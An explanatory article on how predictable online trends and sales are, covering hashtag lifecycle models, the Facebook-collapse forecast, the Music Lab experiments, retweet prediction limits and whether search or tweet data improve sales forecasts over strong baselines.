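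As soon as a hashtag reached a set number of uses, the model forecast when it would burst, peak and fade. The model used only how long the hashtag had taken to reach that number and how closely its early users were connected. When the forecasts were made at 20 uses, half were within an hour of the actual time for each event. Three quarters were within two hours for the burst and the peak, and within four hours for the fade. The largest errors exceeded 200 hours.

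These errors are small partly because the hashtags were short-lived. More than half had faded within ten hours of starting, and a one-hour error is large for a hashtag that peaks in hour 3. Hu and colleagues found that SpikeM's median error was about three hours larger than their own model's for the burst and peak, and eight hours larger for the fade. They did not compare their model with a simple rule, such as predicting the median time for every hashtag.

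The sample was also limited to the 3,000 hashtags with the highest peaks out of 3.3 million in data from 2009, and nobody could have picked these 3,000 in advance. Waiting for more data improves accuracy but can make the forecast too late to be useful. About 10% of the hashtags had already burst by the time they reached 40 uses.

### Are trends getting shorter?

If trends fade faster than they used to, a method trained on old trends will overestimate how long new ones last. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues found that hashtags stayed in Twitter's global top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. A forecaster who applied the 2013 average to 2016 would have overestimated the average stay by 47%.

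A hashtag can leave the top 50 because others overtake it, so a shorter stay does not prove that people lost interest sooner. But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also found that the rises and falls around each peak became steeper, while the average peak height stayed about the same. They found faster changes in film ticket sales, Google searches, Reddit comments and phrases in books too, over periods ranging from six years to a century.

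They attributed this to people producing and consuming more content, which exhausts interest in each topic sooner. The number of tweets using top-50 hashtags rose from 2 million a week in late 2013 to 4 million at the end of 2016, and a simulation with faster posting and reading produced similarly steep curves. This makes the explanation plausible, but changes to Twitter could also have contributed.

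Wikipedia page views and scientific citations showed almost no acceleration. Althoff's method of copying old Wikipedia curves may therefore have lost less accuracy over time than a similar method for Twitter would have. Pinterest claims that trends last longer on its platform than elsewhere, so durations measured on one site may not apply to another.

The Twitter figures measure how long a hashtag stayed in a top 50, and they end in 2016. In 2024–2026, the median surge in searches on Google's Trending Now list lasted 3.3 hours. Because this is a different measure, it does not show that the shortening has continued.

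### Trends that come back

Attention to a trend often falls and then rises again. Cheng and colleagues found that 33% of popular Facebook videos had more than one burst, compared with 59% of image memes. The figure for memes includes some that were already circulating before the data began. Among memes that first appeared in 2014, 40% returned before the end of the year. The share that eventually returned was probably higher, because memes that appeared late in the year had little time to return.

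Memes that returned averaged 15,547 reshares in their first burst, compared with 6,128 for those that did not. But the relationship reversed for the very largest bursts, probably because they had already reached most of the people who would be interested. Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation on a real network of 1.4 million people. A highly contagious meme peaked once, but it peaked twice when they made everyone susceptible again after the first burst.

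The shape of the first decline helps predict whether an image will become popular again. A model using only two measures, the number of reshares per copy of the image and how steeply reshares fell after the peak, had an AUC of 0.81. The second burst was usually smaller, with a median size 28% of the first. The timing of a return was hard to predict, though one meme about daylight saving time came back exactly when people had to change their clocks.

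### The forecast that Facebook would collapse

*Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (Cannarella and Spechler, 2014) predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. It used a model of infectious disease in which people "catch" a social network from its users and recover by leaving it.

In the standard version of this model, users leave at a constant rate. Cannarella and Spechler thought it more realistic that people leave because others have left, so they made recovery contagious too:

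people joining per week = β × I × S / N

people leaving per week = ν × I × R / N

S is the number of potential users, I is the number of current users, R is the number who have left or refuse to join, and N is the total. The rate β determines how quickly joining spreads, and ν determines how quickly leaving spreads. With a ν of 0.05, close to the estimate for Facebook, a population of 100 with 90 users and 10 leavers loses 0.45 users a week. With 50 users and 50 leavers, it loses 1.25 a week.

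They tested the model on MySpace, a social network that peaked in 2008 and had faded by 2011, using Google searches for "MySpace" as a measure of use. Assuming that users' decisions to leave spread from person to person reduced the squared error of the fit by about 75% compared with the standard model. But they fitted the model to data from the whole rise and fall, and they chose MySpace because it had already collapsed.

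Searches for "Facebook" began to fall in 2013. The curve that best fitted the search data dropped to 20% of its peak around the end of 2014. Other curves that fitted almost as well, with up to 15% more squared error, reached that level between July 2014 and February 2016. Across these curves, the assumed share of people who had rejected Facebook at the start ranged from about one in a billion to four in 10,000, so the data barely constrained one of the numbers that determined when the decline would come.

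Cannarella and Spechler also adjusted for a 20% jump in searches in October 2012. They assumed that a change at Google had caused it and multiplied all later values by 0.804. This lowered the 2013 values relative to earlier years, but it did not create the decline during 2013, because it scaled every value that year equally.

More fundamentally, the model could not predict that a network would survive. The number of people who reject the network (R) can only increase, so every network eventually dies if at least one person rejects it at the start. *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks* (Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam, 2016) presents an extension that allows any share of users to stay. Early growth is the same in both models, so Facebook's rise was compatible with either collapse or permanent success.

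Facebook's data scientists answered in January 2014 with a parody. They applied similar reasoning to online data about Princeton and concluded that the university would have no students by 2021. Facebook reported that its monthly users rose from 1.23 billion at the end of 2013 to 2.13 billion at the end of 2017. The forecast they parodied had implied a fall to about 250 million.

Searches for "Facebook" became a worse measure of its use because many people had searched for the name only to reach the website. People who open an app on a phone don't need to search for it, and 945 million of Facebook's monthly users were using it on mobile devices by the end of 2013. Searches were a better guide to the use of MySpace because it declined before most people had switched to apps.

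### Forecasts of Labubu's decline

Wang Ning, chief executive of Labubu's maker, Pop Mart, admitted he could not accurately forecast how long the surge would last, according to Fortune. Financial analysts made several public forecasts about the company in 2025. In September, JPMorgan downgraded the shares and cut its price target for December 2026 by 25% to HK$300, The Peninsula reported.

Pop Mart's next sales figures showed third-quarter growth of 245–250% from a year earlier, well above JPMorgan's forecast of 140%. On 22 October the bank raised its share price target from HK$320 to HK$350, according to The Edge Singapore. Invezz's *Pop Mart stock plunges as Labubu craze starts to fade* (2025) noted that Google searches had fallen since the summer. A shop that cut its orders as soon as searches fell could have missed months of strong sales.

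The brokerage Bernstein was more pessimistic, estimating that Pop Mart's annual revenue growth would peak at 145% in 2025 (The Star, *Pop Mart’s Labubu risks Beanie Babies-style bust*, 2025). Macao News reported that Bernstein's analyst was the only one of 46 to recommend selling the shares, while 42 recommended buying. By then the price had fallen more than 30% from its August peak. In April 2026, *The Labubu Bubble Has Officially Burst* (Donaldson, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the price was about 60% below the peak, which implies a further fall of roughly 40% after Bernstein's warning.

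Bernstein was also right about growth, given the fall in revenue reported in 2026, but this was the easier part of the forecast because growth could have peaked later only if revenue had more than doubled again. Bernstein's published estimate did not include a date when sales would start to fall, which a shop ordering dolls would have needed to know. With 46 analysts covering the company, a single correct dissenter may have been lucky.

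## How much of a trend's success is predictable at all?

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster lacks information or uses a poor model, and better data or methods would reduce that error. It can also be wrong because the outcome depends partly on chance, and some error would then remain however much the forecaster knew. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts the return of a comet with the roll of a die, for which even a perfect forecast can only give the odds.

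### Telling chance from ignorance

Chance puts a ceiling on R², the share of the variation that forecasts explain:

highest possible R² = 1 − (variance among items with identical prospects) / (variance among all items).

Suppose half of all posts get 10 retweets on average and the other half get 30, and that luck spreads the results within each group with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within each group is 100, and the difference between the group averages adds another 100. A forecaster who knows which group each post belongs to will predict 10 or 30 and have an R² of 1 − 100/200 = 0.5, the highest possible because the remaining variation is luck.

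R² should keep rising as researchers add data and improve their models if ignorance causes most of the prediction error, and level off below 1 if chance does. But it could also level off because researchers keep adding the same kinds of data and miss something important. A more direct test is to run the same launch several times and see whether the same items win. Nobody can repeat a real song's release, but an experiment can come close.

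### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. Most participants came from a website for American teenagers. The researchers chose little-known bands, and neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of them.

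The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In eight of them, visitors could see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The ninth showed no counts, so its downloads measured each song's appeal without social influence. Each of the eight worlds had about 700 people, and the ninth had about 1,400. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, the eight worlds listed them from most to least downloaded.

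Every song started with zero downloads, yet the eight worlds ended up with different charts, so appeal alone did not determine success. The song "Lockdown" came first in one world and 40th in another, according to Salganik's book *Bit by Bit*.

Some of these differences would have arisen without social influence. In the first experiment, each of the eight worlds had only about 17 downloads per song, so a few people's tastes could move a song several places. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the ninth world in half 1,000 times and measured how much each song's share of downloads differed between the halves. In both experiments, the shares differed more between the eight worlds than between the halves.

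Visible counts also made success more unequal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song takes everything. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. Salganik and Watts (2009) reported in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that visitors had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50% in the second. For a song in the middle of the chart, the chances were about 7% and 5%. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment, although this difference could have arisen by chance (p ≈ 0.06).

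Appeal still mattered, in that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Market shares varied most for the most appealing songs, so Salganik and Watts suggested that failure is easier to predict than success. But if a song never gets more than 1% of downloads, its market share has little room to vary. When Salganik and colleagues looked at chart positions instead, songs of middling appeal were the least predictable.

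### Does Music Lab resemble a real platform?

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants that inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. However, very appealing songs eventually recovered, which suggests that social influence does not permanently override taste.

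The sociologist van de Rijt argued in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. The original Music Lab data show some of this correction. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and second halves of the downloads in each world. The rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second, and it rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Some of the unpredictability may therefore be temporary, but a trend that lasts a week may end before the best items catch up.

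The site's layout may have mattered as much as social influence, according to a reanalysis by MIT researchers described in MIT News. In the second experiment, the most popular songs were also at the top of the page, where people are more likely to click, so the results can't show whether listeners were copying others or choosing the songs that were easiest to reach. This makes little difference to someone forecasting trends on a platform that also puts popular items first, since both effects help items that gain an early lead.

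Some of what looks like luck can also be ignorance about the audience. When Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 older and more international participants, social influence had similar effects, but some of the songs that did well were different. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

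Music Lab differed from real platforms in ways that could make success either more or less predictable. It had no advertising or critics, and participants could not share opinions, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets. But they also deliberately chose unknown bands, whereas a real forecaster knows that a star's next song will probably reach millions of people. The experiment is good evidence that social influence can make success less predictable, but it cannot show how unpredictable success is on TikTok.

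A company could simulate a launch with language models as the audience, but it should check the simulation against real launches before trusting it. Hashemi and colleagues had 13 models choose and recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. When the songs were listed in random order with popularity counts, all 13 models produced less predictable charts than people had. When the most popular songs came first, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. The models' later choices also did not reliably shift back towards the more appealing songs. The models' task differed too much from the people's for a precise comparison.

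### Predicting retweets before a post spreads

Martin and colleagues looked for the limit of predictability on a real platform, Twitter. They collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites, such as the New York Times and YouTube, and counted retweets until the end of March. After removing spam, they had 852 million tweets by about 51 million users. They trained their models on the first three weeks of February and tested them on the last week.

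The models used only information available before a tweet began to spread, including the linked site, its subject, the time of posting and the user's number of followers. The researchers worked out what users usually tweeted about from the titles of 23 million lists in which other users had grouped accounts by theme. They also calculated the average number of retweets for up to 200 earlier tweets by the same user, and for up to 200 earlier tweets of the same link.

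| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content, including past retweets of the same link | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| User information, including the user's past retweets | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

Adding content information to the last two models barely improved them, and the user's past retweets alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined. The best earlier result for this kind of forecast, by Bakshy and colleagues in 2011, was an R² of about 0.34. More data and better models had improved on that, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

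Martin and colleagues took the small gain from additional information as a sign that much of the remaining error was due to chance. This is plausible, but their content measures were coarse. They recorded a link's topic but not whether the article was funny or the photo striking. Past retweets of the same link should capture some of this, but they aren't available for new links. R² also gives heavy weight to the few largest cascades, and fewer than 3% of the cascades in the data reached ten retweeters, so a different measure of accuracy could lead to a different estimate of the limit.

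### Simulations with perfect knowledge

To separate the effects of chance from those of missing information, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They defined an item's quality as the average number of further people each sharer brings in. When quality was between 0.2 and 0.3, the simulated cascades had about the same average size as the real ones. The researchers ran 1,000 cascades from each of 10,000 starting users at each of 800 quality levels, or 8 billion in total. Like the Music Lab experiment, these repeated runs showed how much outcomes varied when the starting conditions were identical.

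If all items had the same quality and the forecaster knew both that quality and the starting user, the highest possible R² was 0.93. When quality averaged 0.2 but varied between items by 15% of that average, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each item's exact quality. Martin and colleagues think this is probably because more variation produces more high-quality items, whose cascades are larger and vary more.

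Real forecasters have to estimate quality. In another simulation, where every item had a quality of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. A forecaster who knew that all items were equally good could have ignored the estimates, so the drop measures the accuracy lost by relying on bad estimates rather than a true upper limit on accuracy.

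These results cannot show how much of the unexplained variation on Twitter was due to chance. The simulated ceiling on accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.60 with a modest change in one assumption, and the simulation left out tight groups of friends and users' limited attention. The simulation does show that chance alone can make accurate forecasts of single posts impossible.

### Have newer models raised the limit?

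Recent studies have reported R² values well above and well below 0.48. Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026), in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, analysed 32,456 Facebook posts by furniture brands. They scored each post by counting a reaction as 1, a comment as 5 and a share as 10, and predicted the logarithm of the score with an R² of 0.82. But a model given only the brand's name reached 0.69. Most of the predictable variation was therefore between brands, which doesn't help a manager predict which of their own brand's posts will do best.

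The other information still helped, explaining about 42% of the variation that the brand-only model left unexplained. Singh and colleagues do not say that the test posts came later than the training posts, so the model may have learned from posts published during the same campaign as the test posts. Taking logarithms also gives less weight to the rare huge successes that are hardest to predict.

*Modeling Engagement with Brand and Organizational TikTok Videos Using Machine-Assisted Theory-Ensemble Annotation* (2026) tested its models on accounts absent from the training data and reported an R² of 0.27 for likes and 0.16 for shares. Information about a video's content added 0.056 to 0.078 to the R² achieved with follower count and the video's age.

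The gap between 0.82 and 0.16 probably reflects the account information each model had more than any difference in how much luck matters on Facebook and TikTok. Neither study repeated Martin and colleagues' test, so neither shows whether the limit for tweets has changed. A current AI system could read the linked article and examine its pictures, which might raise the low score for content. Earlier studies cited in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) found that people barely beat random guessing when predicting a post's popularity. Software might find patterns that people miss, if those patterns exist.

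### Early popularity predicts without explaining

Forecasts made after an item has begun to spread rely mostly on its early speed. When Shulman and colleagues compared four platforms, predictions from early speed alone were nearly 97% as accurate as those from the full model. Cheng and colleagues found similar results for Facebook photos, with 78% accuracy using timing alone and 79.5% using all features combined.

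Twelve of Shulman and colleagues' 25 measures of early users and their networks were associated with higher popularity on some sites and lower popularity on others. For example, when early users had many links to each other, photos on Flickr tended to become more popular, but songs on Last.fm tended to become less popular. These inconsistent associations make it hard to build a general explanation of popularity from such measures.

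An item may start fast because it is unusually good, because the platform promoted it, or because a few early users happened to like it and pushed it up a chart. A model can forecast further growth without distinguishing these causes, because a fast start tends to lead to further growth in each case.

Hashemi and colleagues found that in the second Music Lab experiment, the choices of the first 30 people in a world predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did. A forecaster using those early choices could therefore have made useful predictions in every world while picking different winners in each. But the forecaster would not have learned what made a song successful, because the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another.

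This limits what a company can do with the forecast. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, so a studio can use it to adjust its advertising, but not to decide which film to make next.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of prediction research, interprets Shulman and colleagues' results as showing that predictability depends mainly on early momentum and not on the quality of the content. The results do not establish this, because Shulman and colleagues did not measure content, and quality may be one reason some items start quickly.

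### Single items and groups

Many businesses do not need to pick a single hit in advance. A clothing shop can stock 100 designs, watch the first week's sales and reorder the ones that sell. Berbeglia, Cebrian and colleagues (2014) describe such "measure and react" strategies as a response to the difficulty of predicting cultural markets. The shop also needs to forecast its total sales to plan staff and storage, but this can be much easier than forecasting the sales of each design.

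Martin and colleagues cite a model from Bakshy and colleagues' work on Twitter that explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades but was almost exactly right on average, with an R² of 0.98. If such a model predicts five retweets for each of 1,000 tweets, some may get none and others 60, but the average should be close to five.

Averaging removed much of the effect of luck in the Music Lab experiments. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's chart position across the eight worlds and found that these averages had a correlation of 0.93 between the two experiments. Outside an experiment, a song has only one history, but a company can average over many songs.

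Suppose the shop expects to sell 100 units of each design, and each forecast is typically off by 80 units, or 80%, because of luck. If the errors are independent, designs that sell better than expected partly offset those that sell worse, so the typical error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of designs. For 100 designs, it is 80 × √100 = 800 units, or 8% of the expected 10,000 sales.

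This does not work for shocks that affect all the designs at once, such as an unusually warm winter or a change in how a platform ranks posts. The last column below adds a shared shock that typically raises or lowers all sales by 20%.

| Number of designs | Error of the total, independent luck only | Error of the total, with a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 25 | 16% | 26% |
| 100 | 8% | 22% |
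| 10,000 | 0.8% | 20% |

Adding designs cannot reduce the error below 20%, because the same shock affects all of them. A forecaster who tests a method only in ordinary years may not discover this limit.

Averaging also reduces error slowly when a few hits account for most of the total. In Shulman and colleagues' Twitter data, 4% of links received more than 81% of the shares. Suppose each of the shop's designs has a 1% chance of selling 5,050 units and otherwise sells 50. The average is still 100 per design, so the shop expects to sell 10,000 units from 100 designs. But there is a 37% chance that it will have no hits and sell only 5,000. The typical error of the total is about 50%, and the shop would need roughly 2,500 designs to reduce it to 10%. Early sales are especially useful in this case because the shop can order 50 of each design and then buy more of any that take off, provided the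 supplier can deliver before interest fades.

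## Do online mentions and searches predict what people buy?

Counts of online mentions and searches often rise and fall with sales, and most published studies report that adding them improves sales forecasts. Few of those studies compared their forecasts with a strong baseline, and when researchers did, the improvement was usually small or disappeared. The signals seem most useful before a product goes on sale, when there are no past sales to base a forecast on.

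### Testing incremental value

A signal has incremental value for a shop only if adding it to a model that already uses past sales, prices, promotions and the season improves forecasts of later sales. A high correlation between the signal and sales doesn't show this. Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a board game before Christmas with two models, one using last year's sales and this year's planned promotions, and the other adding an index of the previous week's searches for the game. The search index has incremental value only if the second model's forecasts are more accurate.

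| Week | Search index | Actual sales | Forecast without searches | Forecast with searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 110 | 105 |
| 2 | 30 | 150 | 140 | 155 |
| 3 | 50 | 240 | 250 | 225 |
| 4 | 60 | 310 | 290 | 290 |

Adding search data to a model of the shop's weekly game sales reduces its average error by only 10%, from 12.5 games to 11.25. Searches and sales have a correlation of 0.996, but most of it comes from Christmas, which the shop could anticipate without search data.

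A close fit to past sales doesn't show incremental value either, because the analyst chose the model's weights to match those sales. A model fitted to 24 past results using eight columns of random numbers would explain about 35% of their variation on average, but would be useless for predicting the 25th.

The signal also has to arrive in time. A nowcast of this week's sales can't help a shop whose supplier needs six weeks to deliver.

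Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2018), in *Demand forecasting with user-generated online information*, reviewed 61 studies that used searches, posts or reviews to forecast outcomes such as unemployment, flu, tourism and sales. They found that 95% of the studies favoured using the online data, but only 18% had adequate baselines. Of the 14 studies that covered consumer goods, 13 reported an improvement, 3 had adequate baselines, and 4 forecast more than one step ahead.

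In many of the 61 studies, the only comparison was between a model that included online data and the same model without them. This shows how much the online data add to that model, but a shop has no reason to use either version if a persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, is more accurate than both.

### Blogs, tweets and box-office revenue

Some of the earliest work was on books. In 2005, Gruhl and colleagues built automated queries that searched blogs for mentions of books to predict spikes in their sales. *Predicting the Future With Social Media* (Asur and Huberman, 2010) applied a similar idea to films, and its results became widely cited.

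Asur and Huberman collected 2.89 million tweets about 24 films that opened in the United States between November 2009 and February 2010. They counted tweets per hour during the week before each film's release and used the counts to explain its opening-weekend revenue. They compared tweets with prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game in which players trade shares in films with play money. The table gives the adjusted R², which is R² corrected for the number of variables in the model.

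| Information used | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Average tweets per hour | 0.80 |
| Tweets per hour on each of the seven days | 0.93 |
| The same, plus the number of cinemas | 0.973 |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange prices, plus the number of cinemas | 0.965 |

*In Quest of Significance* (Kolchyna, Souza and colleagues, 2015) describes the best of these results as 97.3% accuracy, but the figure is an adjusted R², which measures how much of the variation in revenue the model explains, not how close its forecasts are. If the films' opening revenues had a standard deviation of $30 million, for example, an adjusted R² of 0.973 would leave a typical error of about 30 × √(1 − 0.973) = $4.9 million. That is small compared with the $142 million that *Twilight: New Moon* took, but almost 19 times the $263,941 that *Transylmania* took.

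Asur and Huberman also reported no test on films outside the 24. Their best model had nine numbers to estimate, one for each of seven days of tweets, one for the number of cinemas, and a constant. Adjusted R² corrects for this on average, but it doesn't show how well the model would forecast new films. With so few films, the gap between adjusted R² values of 0.973 and 0.965 is weak evidence that tweets predicted better than the play-money market.

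It is also unclear how much the tweets added to what a studio already knew. Studios know before release how many cinemas will show a film, and adding that number cut the unexplained variation from 7% to 2.7%. Asur and Huberman did not report a model that used the number of cinemas without tweets or market prices. Tweets alone could also be misleading. *Avatar* had only 11% fewer tweets per hour than *New Moon* before release, but took 46% less on its opening weekend.

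To predict second-weekend revenue, Asur and Huberman added the ratio of positive to negative tweets, which raised the adjusted R² from 0.79 to 0.92. This could help with films like *The Blind Side*, whose ratio rose from 5.0 to 9.7 after release and whose revenue grew from $34 million to $40.1 million. But the models left out first-weekend revenue, which any cinema would know by then and would surely use.

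The films were also easier to track than films in general, because Asur and Huberman dropped some whose tweets were hard to identify. They left out *2012*, for example, because people also tweet about the year.

Later work questioned whether Twitter users represent film audiences. Wong, Sen and Chiang (2012), in *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won't Tell the Whole Story?*, compared opinions on Twitter with those on IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. They found that Twitter users could differ from other users in their ratings and in how much they preferred Oscar nominees. A model can correct for such a bias if it is the same for every film, but not if it varies unpredictably. Studios may also distort the data. Schaer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that Twitter sentiment was often manipulated upwards before a film's release and fell once real viewers commented.

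Some evidence suggests that social media data can improve box-office models. Bogaert and colleagues compared models with and without such data, and *Towards Data-Driven Decision-Making in the Korean Film Industry* reports that the data improved the models significantly and that Facebook data was more useful than Twitter data.

### Searches compared with other public data

Google (2013) claimed that searches for a film's trailer four weeks before release, together with the time of year and whether the film belonged to a franchise, could predict opening-weekend revenue with "94% accuracy". This could mean that the model explained 94% of the variation in revenue or that it missed by 6% on average, which are very different results. The figure also does not measure how much the searches added to the prediction, since a new instalment of a popular series released at a busy time of year is likely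 to open well whatever people search for.

*What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) summarises work by Yahoo researchers who used search volume to forecast films' opening-weekend revenue, video games' first-month sales and songs' positions on the Billboard Hot 100. They made these forecasts days to weeks ahead. Search volume alone helped predict all three outcomes, but models built from other public data often did better. Adding search volume to those models generally improved the forecasts modestly.

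Goel uses Cold Bay, Alaska, to show why search-based forecasts should be compared with simpler ones. A forecaster who says "cloudy" there every day will be right 97% of the time. Similarly, a model that predicts high revenue for every sequel in 4,000 cinemas may do well without any search data.

Even a modest improvement can be useful. Search data is cheap, arrives quickly and covers almost any product, while the data for a good baseline can be hard to assemble. Goel suggested that these advantages may matter more than any gain in accuracy.

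Schaer and colleagues repeated a test that Choi and Varian published in 2012 and showed how much the choice of baseline matters. The original test compared two forecasts of American sales of motor vehicles and parts, one with Google search data and one without. Schaer and colleagues added forecasts from three standard methods. Exponential smoothing averages past sales and gives recent months more weight, and the Holt-Winters method extends it to follow growth and seasonal patterns. The errors below are average percentage errors for forecasts one month ahead.

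| Forecast | June 2005 to July 2011 | December 2007 to June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal autoregressive model | 6.34% | 8.87% |
| The same model with Google searches | 5.67% | 6.97% |
| Persistence | 6.88% | 5.87% |
| Exponential smoothing | 6.70% | 5.75% |
| Holt-Winters | 4.37% | 4.84% |

Adding searches to the original model reduced its error by 11% over the whole period and by 21% during the recession of 2007–2009. But Holt-Winters, which uses no online data, had an error 23% lower than the model with searches over the whole period. During the recession, even persistence was more accurate than the model with searches. These results show that a signal can improve a weak model without improving on the best forecast available. They don't establish that Holt-Winters is the best method for car sales, because they come from only one series and none of the differences was statistically significant.

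Findings from other studies of car sales are also mixed. Schaer and colleagues list several that reported that searches or forum posts improved forecasts, but a 2013 study by Barreira and colleagues found little support for using searches.

### Video games after launch

Schaer and colleagues then ran their own test on 78 video games, including titles from the *Call of Duty* and *FIFA* series. They used weekly worldwide sales of physical copies and Google searches for each game. The games went on sale after November 2005, and the data ended in February 2015. They stopped following each game once it had reached 95% of its recorded sales, because many later weeks had no sales.

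As it would in real use, the model had to forecast sales six weeks ahead using only searches made at least six weeks before those sales. It learned from a fixed number of recent weeks, made a forecast, then moved forward in time and repeated this.

The table shows each method's average error relative to persistence, so 1.188 means an error 18.8% larger.

| Forecast | 1 week ahead, 20 weeks of data | 6 weeks ahead, 20 weeks of data | 1 week ahead, 52 weeks of data | 6 weeks ahead, 52 weeks of data |
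|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 1.147 | 1.339 | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| The same model with searches | 1.188 | 1.252 | 1.005 | 0.985 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.066 | 1.090 | 1.038 | 1.040 |
| Persistence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 20 weeks of data, adding searches to the autoregressive model increased its error by about 4% for forecasts one week ahead and reduced it by about 6% for forecasts six weeks ahead. Persistence easily beat the model both with and without searches. With 52 weeks of data, the model with searches was 1.5% better than persistence six weeks ahead, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

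Adding searches made the model's three-week-ahead forecasts less accurate early in a game's life and more accurate later. For forecasts made 28 to 35 weeks after launch, the model's error was 66.5% above persistence with searches and 56.0% above it without them. After the first year, the error was 11.0% above persistence with searches and 16.1% above it without them. One would expect the opposite if people looked up new games because they were thinking of buying them and old ones because they were stuck on a level.

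These results are clearer evidence against the model than against searches. Schaer and colleagues added searches to an autoregressive model rather than to the stronger methods, exponential smoothing and persistence, and acknowledged that this could make the comparison unfair. Searches might have improved one of the stronger methods, although the poor results do not make this seem likely.

The models also had no information about price cuts or promotions. Sales of older games jump when something renews interest in them, and a publisher usually knows about its own discounts in advance. A model that included planned promotions could therefore have beaten persistence, and the test cannot show whether adding search data would have improved that model's forecasts.

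### Retailers with their own data

*The Operational Value of Social Media Information* (Cui, Gallino and colleagues, 2018) tested whether public information from Facebook could improve an online clothing retailer's forecasts of its daily sales. The study also used detailed internal data on the retailer's operations. According to Schaer and colleagues, Cui's team reported more accurate forecasts and found that nonlinear models made the best use of the social media data.

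Schaer and colleagues objected that the paper gave too little information about how the company had made the forecasts that the new models beat. The objection is fair, because a model can beat a company's forecast for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Suppose a company's own forecasts miss by 10 units a day, a new model using only internal data misses by 8, and adding Facebook data lowers this to 7. The total error falls by 30%, but adding Facebook data to the new model reduces its error by only 12.5%. The objection matters much less when comparing two models that differ only in whether they use Facebook data.

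Searches may help even when they do not name the product. Boone and colleagues (2018), cited by Schaer and colleagues, used Google searches to forecast sales of individual speciality foods and reported better accuracy. One of their search terms for a wine and cheese product was "gifts for colleagues". The result is plausible because people who search for that phrase may want a present but not have chosen one. However, such searches probably rise every December, so they are useful only if they improve on a model that already accounts for Christmas. Schaer and colleagues questioned whether forecasts a single step ahead, as in this study, are useful to a business that has to keep stock.

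Forecasting an individual product is harder than forecasting a whole category. Geva and colleagues found larger errors at the product level because the data were noisier. Jun and colleagues could not improve forecasts for netbooks worldwide or for the Nintendo Wii, a games console. However, Schaer and colleagues found several studies reporting that the sentiment of customer reviews improved forecasts for individual electronic products. One of these, by Lau and colleagues, compared only models that included online data, so it cannot show whether adding the reviews improved the forecasts.

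Many of the other positive results come from studies of one company each. Liu et al. (2021) used 71 weeks of data from a Chinese start-up that sold through social media, and reported that data on customer engagement dramatically increased accuracy. *Unveiling the power of social networks in demand prediction* used a year of daily sales for sneakers in two colours, along with likes, comments and shares on the retailer's Facebook page. Activity on a retailer's own page depends partly on what the retailer posts. If it advertises the white sneakers on Monday, both likes and sales may rise on Tuesday. If the baseline forecast leaves out the advertising schedule, the likes would get credit for information the retailer already had.

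### Products that people seldom discuss

*Using Twitter to Predict Sales* (Dijkman, Ipeirotis and colleagues, 2015) compared an international printing company's weekly sales with 12,780 tweets that mentioned it in four European countries from January 2012 to September 2013. Software sorted the tweets by whether a person or an organisation had posted them and whether they were positive.

Sales correlated most clearly with positive tweets by people and had little relationship with the total number of tweets. The table shows the highest correlation between these positive tweets and sales one to four weeks later.

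| Country | Tweets per week | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| France | 20 | None found |
| Germany | 35 | None found |
| Netherlands | 41 | 0.38 |
| Spain | 45 | 0.34 |

A correlation of 0.38 means the tweets explain about 14% of the variation in sales. Even this may overstate the relationship, because Dijkman and colleagues calculated more than 200 correlations for Spain and the Netherlands, using different types of tweet and different delays. The company also sold most at the end of the year, and positive tweets increased from September to November. Dijkman and colleagues thought customers probably began looking at the products in autumn, tweeted about them, and bought them later. If so, the tweets reflected seasonal demand, which the company could have predicted from its previous sales.

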